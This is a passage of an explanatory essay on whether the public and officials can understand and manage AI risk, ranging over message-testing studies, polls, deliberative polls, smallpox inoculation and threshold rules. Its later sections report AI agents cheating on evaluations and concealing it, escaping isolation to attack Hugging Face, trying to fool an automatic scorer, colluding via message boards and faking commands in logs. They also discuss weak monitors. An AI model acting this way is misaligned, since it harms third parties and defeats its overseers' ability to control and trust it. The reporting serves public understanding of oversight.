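The test only ranks messages against one another, so this result does not support their suggestion that many people are unable to engage with extinction. Someone who understood and believed a message about extinction could still choose the one about jobs each time, perhaps because they would know what to ask a representative to do about unemployment. The ranking would be the same whether the extinction messages moved nobody or moved people strongly but less than the others did.

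Their focus groups also show that caring about a danger, understanding it and acting on it politically are separate. Participants cared a great deal about losing their jobs, a danger everyone understands, but they seldom connected it with politics and thought retraining was their own responsibility. The wording of individual messages also mattered. One message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt what was real, worsened the results for the whole mental health theme.

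Their psychological explanation of why warnings of extinction fail relies partly on terror management theory, the idea that people defend themselves against reminders of death by clinging to their existing views. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that this happens with AI. For a project published in 2022, 21 laboratories repeated one of the theory's classic experiments and found little or no effect, although some of the theory's defenders dispute how the project analysed its data.

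The team works at the Seismic Foundation (which campaigns on AI), the campaign agency Blue State, and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They believe the risk of extinction is real, so they had no obvious motive to find that messages about it fail. But they were asking, as campaigners, what gets people to act, and they did not ask respondents to explain any of the dangers.

### Extinction headlines and present harms

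In 2024 two political scientists at the University of Zurich measured whether people change the particular belief that a story is about, which is closer to measuring understanding. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants in three groups read five headlines with short summaries, either about existential risks, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI, while a control group read none.

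People who read five headlines about existential risks rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These increases are modest, but the headlines gave little explanation. Participants also distinguished existential risks from immediate ones. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that most people cannot engage with the subject at all, although an average could hide a large group who did not react.

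Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. In the third and largest experiment, such readers rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance.

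The distraction complaint can also be about institutions. Some researchers think a focus on the distant future makes documented harms less visible to funders and regulators, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not settle this. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides one version of the complaint into steps and doubts each of them. For example, if warnings about extinction and investment in AI rose together, the release of ChatGPT may have caused both.

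One of Hoes and Gilardi's findings does suggest a failure of understanding. Participants thought existential risks were much less likely than immediate ones, which is reasonable. But when asked how significant each would be if it happened, they rated the two about equally, which looks like scope neglect. In the third experiment everyone rated both kinds, so unlike respondents in the bird survey, they could have noticed the difference in size. The rating scale may have contributed, because someone who has given mass unemployment an 8 out of 10 can rate the end of humanity only two points higher.

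### Concern in the polls

Many people say they are worried about AI when pollsters ask them directly. Trippenbach and colleagues cite surveys in which about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 77% were concerned that people would use it to stir up political chaos. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned.

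The answers change when people compare AI with other problems. The Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries that same month, and respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. People can rank AI below these problems and still worry about it. The ranking reflects how much attention they give AI, and is weak evidence of how they would respond to a good explanation.

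Concern is also a poor measure of knowledge. Someone who has only seen the *Terminator* films and someone who has read Carlsmith's six premises can both tick "very concerned". To test whether an explanation of AI risk worked, researchers would need problems like those in the radon study. They might tell readers that some AI systems can recognise when they are being tested, then ask what a company should conclude if its new system passes every safety test. A reader who answers that the system must be safe has not understood the explanation, however worried they are.

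### Why informed people can move further apart

Knowing more science does not always bring people closer to agreement about a risk, which suggests that ignorance is not the main obstacle. In a 2012 study of 1,540 American adults, Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues found that people who scored higher on science and arithmetic were slightly less concerned about climate change than the rest, and more divided. Higher scores went with more concern among people who value equality and collective responsibility, and with less among those who value authority and individual enterprise.

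In another experiment, Kahan's team randomly divided 1,111 people into groups and gave some of them a table of results from an imaginary trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream did harm, because 75% of its users improved compared with 84% of the others, but the larger number, 223, makes it look effective. Most people got this wrong, and those who were good with numbers did better.

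The rest saw the same figures labeled as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. They were more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their politics, by 45 percentage points among those who were good with numbers and 25 among the others. Kahan argues that numerate people accept their first impression when they like it and do the calculation when they don't. The evidence that numeracy makes the bias worse is weaker than the evidence for the bias itself, because a preregistered replication by Emil Persson and colleagues in 2021 did not reliably find that numeracy had this effect.

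Kahan thinks it is sensible for each of these people to believe what their group believes, even though the result is bad for everyone. One person's opinion about guns has almost no effect on gun laws, but an opinion their group rejects can lose them friends.

His experiment on nanotechnology, published in 2009, is the closest to AI, because more than 80% of the participants had heard little or nothing about the subject. People with opposing values held similar views when they were given no further information, but disagreed when they read two short paragraphs, one about benefits and one about risks. Among those who read the paragraphs, 86% of people who favoured authority and enterprise thought the benefits would outweigh the risks, compared with 23% of those who favoured equality and community.

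So far, general concern about AI in the United States has not split along party lines. Pew found in 2025 that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. That could change if opinions about AI became a sign of which party someone belongs to, and then better explanations would not bring the two sides together.

### What people do with several days and a briefing

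Kahan's participants read alone for a few minutes. In a deliberative poll, a format devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing papers, let them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again with the same questions. In September 2019, about 500 American voters took part in one over four days near Dallas. Among Republicans, support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the questions that had divided them most sharply.

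In October 2023, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta held a deliberative poll on how AI chatbots should behave, for example whether they should act like people. The 1,545 participants, from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, ended with a more favourable view of AI than they started with. Meta makes chatbots and paid for the event, so it had an interest in that outcome. A change of opinion also doesn't show that people understood more, since one-sided briefing papers could produce it.

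Two citizens' juries that met in Coventry and Manchester in 2019 give better evidence of comprehension. Each jury's 18 members spent five days considering whether accuracy or explanation matters more in AI systems, since the most accurate systems are often the hardest to explain. For diagnosing strokes, most jurors preferred accuracy. For choosing job applicants and dealing with offenders, they gave more weight to an explanation, which a rejected applicant could use to challenge the decision. The jurors applied an unfamiliar concept differently to different cases, and had good reasons for doing so.

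The juries were small, and neither they nor the poll dealt with loss of control. But the juries show that ordinary people can follow a difficult question about AI if they have enough time. The jurors had five days, which is much longer than most voters will ever spend on it.

### What officials know

Tests of politicians' knowledge are rare because politicians have little to gain from taking one. Around 2012, the Royal Statistical Society asked British members of parliament for the chance of getting two heads from two coin tosses, which is 25%. Of the 97 who answered, 40% got it right. When the society asked again about ten years later, 52% did. Anyone who wants to follow Carlsmith's estimate of the danger has to do the same kind of multiplication six times, but a teacher could fill this gap in knowledge in an afternoon.

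Surveys about AI mostly ask officials to judge themselves. In a 2025 paper, Sophia Hatz and colleagues report two surveys of local officials in the United States, from 2022 and 2023. Many officials felt underprepared and poorly informed about AI. Most still supported government oversight, and support among Republican officials rose to a majority between the two surveys. Officials who feel uninformed about AI may still be able to understand it, and feeling uninformed can be a good reason to ask for advice.

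More information does not always help officials who already have a view. In an experiment, Martin Baekgaard and colleagues asked 954 Danish politicians to interpret figures on the performance of public and private services. The politicians misread figures that conflicted with their ideology, as Kahan's participants had. Giving them more evidence made the misreading worse.

Studies of briefings usually measure interest or behavior rather than learning. In an experiment published in 2023, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and Daniel Schiff emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. Messages with a story and messages with expert information were about equally effective, and both got more legislators to follow links than a plain message did. Following a link shows interest but not what the legislator understood. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues have described 43 sessions of *Intelligence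 Rising*, a role-playing exercise about an AI race that has included policymakers. They report how the players behaved, including how hard they found it to cooperate. Measuring what officials learn from such an exercise would require testing them before and after it, and again some months later.

Speeches are even weaker evidence of understanding. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a well-known warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament in September 2023. Her speech shows that the warning had reached her office. She may have understood the argument behind it well, but the speech doesn't show whether she did.

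### Disagreement, inattention and interest

Officials who do nothing about a risk may have failed to understand it, but they may also disagree, be busy, or have a reason to ignore it. Bareis and his co-authors disagree, for example. They examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and concluded that many of the claims were speculative and poorly supported. They may be wrong, but they have surely had the idea explained to them.

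Disagreement can also come from values. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos about AI. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, puts human survival first and wants strict international limits. The investor Marc Andreessen puts growth first and sees regulation as a threat to it. The Distributed AI Research Institute puts justice for marginalised communities first and wants people to be able to refuse harmful systems. The comparison uses only one text for each camp, so it cannot show how many people hold each view. Still, explaining MIRI's argument to Andreessen again would probably not change his mind, because he wants a different future. He also invests in technology companies, which makes it hard to separate his values from his interests.

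Inattention is probably the most common problem in government. Lahlou (2025) argues in *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* that the amount and complexity of information are overwhelming institutions as well as individuals. One of his examples is that rules requiring a human to oversee an algorithm fail when the overseer has no time to examine it. He does not measure the overload, but the example is convincing. An overseer with 200 cases a day will approve nearly all of them, even if they understand the system perfectly. Hiring more overseers would give each one more time per case, but it would not help someone who lacks the concepts to understand the system.

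People can easily mistake an official's opposition to an AI bill for a failure to understand the risks. In 2024, for example, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers test their most advanced models for catastrophic risks and held them liable for some harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it took no account of where people would use them. He was also under pressure from technology companies, many of them based in his state. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents.

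## Whether people can manage a danger they understand only in part

Doctors were preventing smallpox about 150 years before anyone showed that microbes cause disease, so people can sometimes manage a danger they understand only in part. This is evidence against the last step of the argument about human limits, which is that people cannot manage what they do not understand. If that step were right, laws like California's SB 53, which makes companies assess risks that nobody fully understands, could achieve very little.

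### Smallpox before germ theory

During an epidemic in Boston in 1721, the physician Zabdiel Boylston began inoculating healthy people by putting matter from smallpox sores into small cuts in their skin. The minister Cotton Mather had urged the town's doctors to try this after hearing about it from Onesimus, a West African man he had enslaved, who had been inoculated himself. Inoculation usually caused a mild case of smallpox and left the patient immune, though nobody knew why.

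Boylston inoculated roughly 240 people, and six of them died, or one in 40. Roughly 5,900 Bostonians caught smallpox in the usual way, and about 840 of them died, or one in seven. This was not a fair trial, because the people who chose inoculation may have been healthier or richer. But a nearly sixfold difference was a good reason to continue. Doctors in England soon collected similar figures. Inoculated patients could infect others, so many towns later kept them in separate hospitals until they recovered.

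In May 1796 Edward Jenner, an English country doctor, took matter from a cowpox sore on a milkmaid's hand and put it into the arm of an eight-year-old boy, James Phipps. In July he inoculated the boy with smallpox, and the boy did not fall ill. Eighty years passed before Robert Koch showed, in 1876, that a particular microbe causes a particular disease, anthrax.

Vaccinators could correct two serious mistakes by observing who fell ill, without a theory of immunity. Jenner thought that one vaccination protected a person for life, but by the 1820s vaccinated people were catching smallpox, mostly mildly. Prussia began revaccinating its army recruits in 1834. In 1861, at Rivalta in Italy, doctors who passed the vaccine from one child to the next gave dozens of children syphilis. Over the following decades, vaccinators increasingly took vaccine from calves instead.

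These doctors knew that smallpox passed from person to person and that survivors rarely caught it again. That was enough for them to choose a measure, count the results and take precautions while they were still unsure.

### Failures that people survive and learn from

This way of managing smallpox depended on the failures being limited and visible. The disaster at Rivalta harmed dozens of children, and doctors elsewhere heard about it and changed their methods. If the first serious failure of a technology permanently removes people's control over it, they can't change their methods afterward. People also can't learn from a failure that stays hidden, and a capable AI system might have reasons to hide one.

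People can correct most AI failures after they happen. When a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, for example, its developer can find out, fix the system and test it again. The objection applies to loss of control, and it is weaker if smaller failures come first and resemble the large one closely enough for people to learn from them.

The speed of change could also leave too little time to learn. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. To show the effect on decisions, the paper imagines the twentieth century running ten times faster, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and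 filled with far more risks".

Jenner published his findings in 1798, so Prussia took 36 years to act on his mistake about lifelong protection. If technology moved ten times as fast and institutions did not speed up, 360 years' worth of technological change would happen before anyone corrected a similar error. The premise may be wrong, and Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves expect slower progress in fields that need slow or expensive experiments. But even a much smaller acceleration would leave less time for trial and error.

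### Acting early or waiting for evidence

Regulators faced a related difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, long before AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge pointed out that a technology is easiest to change when it is new, but that is also when people know least about its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

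Leaded petrol, for example, went on sale in the United States in 1923, when companies could still have chosen another additive fairly cheaply. By the 1970s there was strong evidence that the lead harmed children, but refiners and carmakers had built their products around it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. Ignorance was only part of the problem, because several public health scientists had warned about the lead in 1925 and the industry had money at stake.

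Collingridge advised people to choose technologies whose faults they could discover quickly and correct easily, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. By that standard, a company is in a better position if it runs an AI model on its own servers than if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It can withdraw a model from its own servers but cannot recall copies of published weights.

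The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report describes a similar "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. A government that acts early may commit itself to measures that do not work, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Collingridge was concerned that technologies become harder to change over time. The evidence dilemma would exist even if they did not, because the harm could occur before the evidence was conclusive.

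It helps to ask which mistake people could undo. If a government requires six months of testing for a model that turns out to be safe, the public loses six months of its benefits, but the government can repeal the rule. If a developer publishes the weights of a model that turns out to be dangerous, nobody can recall them. This favours caution before irreversible steps, but rules can be hard to reverse too. Officials get used to them, and large companies that can afford to comply may want to keep them because they hold back smaller competitors.

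### Rules that take effect at a threshold

Companies and governments can partly avoid the dilemma by agreeing in advance which test results would require which precautions. When the results arrive, they can act without first having to explain fully how the system works or argue about what to do. Similarly, Carlsmith's engineer can test for bad behaviour without knowing what happens inside a system.

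OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a rule of this kind. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model is at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, given suitable tools and access, it can find security flaws that nobody knew about and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended systems, all without human direction. People can test whether a model can do this without knowing how it does it.

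OpenAI started acting before it was sure that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical level. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded that the model had reached that level. It released GPT-6 Astra two days later with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections.

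The restrictions include stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model and monitoring of its tool use, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also misclassify legitimate users' work as misuse and stop it, even when the work has nothing to do with cybersecurity.

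This is good evidence that a company can act on a danger it has not fully explained. It is weaker evidence that the precautions were sufficient, because OpenAI itself wrote the rule, ran the tests and decided that the safeguards justified a release. A threshold also covers only the abilities that somebody thought to define, so it offers little protection against unforeseen ones.

### When the measurement fails

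Threshold rules depend on measurements, which can fail when they are most needed. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same software. For instance, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer to a task. Its estimated time horizon at a 50% success rate depended on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

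| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a rule required stronger safeguards once a model's horizon passed 40 hours, a normal working week. GPT-5.6 Sol would have been below the threshold by METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, and above it by the other two methods.

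Each method has a drawback. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with a skill the task was not designed to measure, although finding and exploiting flaws in a test is itself a worrying skill. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

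METR called none of the figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other test scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. That judgement seems reasonable, but thresholds are meant to reduce reliance on such judgements.

METR also commented on how well OpenAI could detect misbehaviour. OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model cheating and concealing what it had done, and the company had told METR about these cases. METR called this "a reassuring sign" because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. It said it would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. When METR published this on 26 June, some of OpenAI's models were already doing something more serious.

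### What people missed before the Hugging Face attack

That summer OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) can exploit security flaws. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without open internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

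People at OpenAI had seen signs of this weeks earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board in late May, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, the day after METR's post, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board, but decided they did not need to stop it.

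In early July the agents' activity disabled an internal service. Security staff found that the agents had taken control of it. The staff repaired the service and let the tests resume on 7 July. The leaders in charge of the response either did not know about the message board or did not see why it mattered. By the next day the agents had a new message board.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was safe. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to investigate, and on 20 July they connected their agents with the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights that they learned of the connection when they asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login credentials and heard that it had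 already done so. OpenAI recognised its own agents' work nine days after the break-in began and about eight weeks after the first sightings.

The staff had the concepts they needed. On 27 June they correctly identified both the test and the message board, but they misjudged how much these mattered, and what one team knew did not reach another. OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. METR had been right that the company could detect misbehaviour, but detecting it did not lead staff to stop it.

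### What investigators learned about the agents' motives

The first explanation of the attack was that the agents were trying to copy the answers to their test. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents had been looking for solutions in Hugging Face's datasets. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. They reached a different conclusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

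To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting a particular flaw. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without exploiting its flaw. But they had read about the test and expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents' effort against Hugging Face went into learning how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

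The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how they had obtained the flag, so breaking into Hugging Face gained them nothing. In its account, OpenAI still calls looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident, though it also describes the attempts to fool the scorer. The two accounts agree on most events but differ on which motive mattered more.

Impossible tasks were part of the cause. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded similar cheating during training, which may have made the behaviour more common. It cannot say how much of the attack this explains.

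About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Nobody could read all of this in six days, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators could check only part of the results.

The records were also incomplete and partly false. The investigators had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test, but they could not rule out having missed less obvious ones. OpenAI had limited their work to the period up to 13 July, so they did not study what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems later that month.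 They also did not study how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the expert investigators, lists five things she had wrong at the start, including the number of agents and what they were after. She also had not expected the agents to put their own tasks at risk to help other agents. But she could understand each of these facts once she had the evidence, which suggests that human concepts were enough to understand the behaviour, even though it was unforeseen.

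OpenAI could also have prevented the attack without understanding any of the motives. Stopping the run on 27 June would probably have been enough, at least for a while. After the attack, the company cut off outside network access for this kind of work and removed the service that the agents had misused. A commenter on Cotra's essay asks why OpenAI had not used machines with no internet connection. OpenAI's reason was that some tasks required downloading software, but its later restrictions suggest that it could have accepted more inconvenience from the beginning.

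The incident resembles the smallpox doctors' mistakes in that the damage was limited, people found out, and OpenAI changed its methods. Cotra is not sure that the next warning will be as clear. These agents were trying to deceive an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people, but she thinks later ones could hide much better. She expects that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a secret operation running inside an AI company. She bases this personal forecast partly on how much worse this incident was than earlier ones.

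### AI systems as forecasters

If people cannot keep up with AI, they might use AI to help them. Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend building tools for forecasting and decision-making now, so that people are already using them when progress speeds up. They add that some problems will arrive before AI is good enough to solve them, and that people have to settle others in advance, such as how to share power.

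Forecasting is the easiest of these uses to test. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. Half of each question set comes from data series such as share prices, and the second half comes from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people forecast events such as elections. On the second half, called "market questions", a system from Cassi AI became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median.

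The institute's test gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system, so the data are quite compatible with equal accuracy, but the intervals are wide enough to also allow a modest difference either way. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and the AI systems have mostly answered other questions since then, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

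In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* had already criticised the comparison. The superforecasters answered many questions under time pressure and without working in teams, although teamwork usually makes them more accurate. Most of the questions with known answers were short-term, which suits machines. Some AI systems also seemed to copy the market's forecasts. When OpenAI's older GPT-4.5 was given those forecasts, its own had a correlation of 0.994 with them.

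The pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) examined this last problem in August in *The Copier Line*. ForecastBench converts Brier scores into an index, (1 − √Brier score) × 100, on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50. Dominus calculated that a forecaster who repeated the market price given in the question would score about 71. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 68 when given the price and 51.5 without it, hardly better than always answering 50%.

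Dominus then compared 527 entries with the market price they had been given. 442 did significantly worse, and after correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The result supports the institute's claim that the two are about equal, but it does not clearly show that either adds anything to the market price. The analysis needs checking because it is one person's work on a changing leaderboard, though Dominus published the method and the code.

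Even if AI systems truly matched human forecasters, they would not help much with the gravest AI risks. A good record of forecasting interest rates a month ahead is a reason to trust a system's next interest rate forecast, but it is little evidence that the system can forecast an event that has never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about human forecasters. Good Judgment also found that AI systems still have trouble writing clear questions on complex subjects, and people who had overlooked a danger would need help writing those questions.

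### Advice that nobody can check

People can use a forecaster they do not understand if they can compare its forecasts with what happens. Advice is harder to rely on when there is no outcome to check it against, as the Hugging Face investigators found. One of their analysis agents described an incident without making clear that the agent involved had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and it replied that the first may have made the behaviour sound too worrying. The investigators saw no sign that either analysis agent was lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

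More AI reviewers, like more human forecasters, help only if they make different mistakes. Two reviewers that each miss one problem in ten will both miss only one in a hundred if their mistakes are independent, but they may both miss one in ten if they are copies of one model with the same blind spot. Copies might also cooperate with the system they are reviewing, as agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol cooperated with other agents in the attack. OpenAI is nevertheless spending more on automatic monitoring of its agents' reasoning, because people cannot read it fast enough.

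Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, are more optimistic. They argue that people can responsibly use systems whose workings they do not understand, provided they know roughly what the systems do and have well-trained judgement. In one example, software wrongly identifies an unarmed person as a threat. A security guard looks at the video, sees that the person has no weapon, and takes no action.

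The guard needs to see the video and have time to look at it, but does not need to know why the software made the mistake. Kahneman and Klein found that good judgement also requires practice with clear feedback. Nobody has had such practice with a system much more capable than people. Wood and Rebera accept that a person supervising a machine may be too slow to intervene or trust it too readily. Like the guard, the Hugging Face investigators could look at the original records, but they had six days to read about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long.
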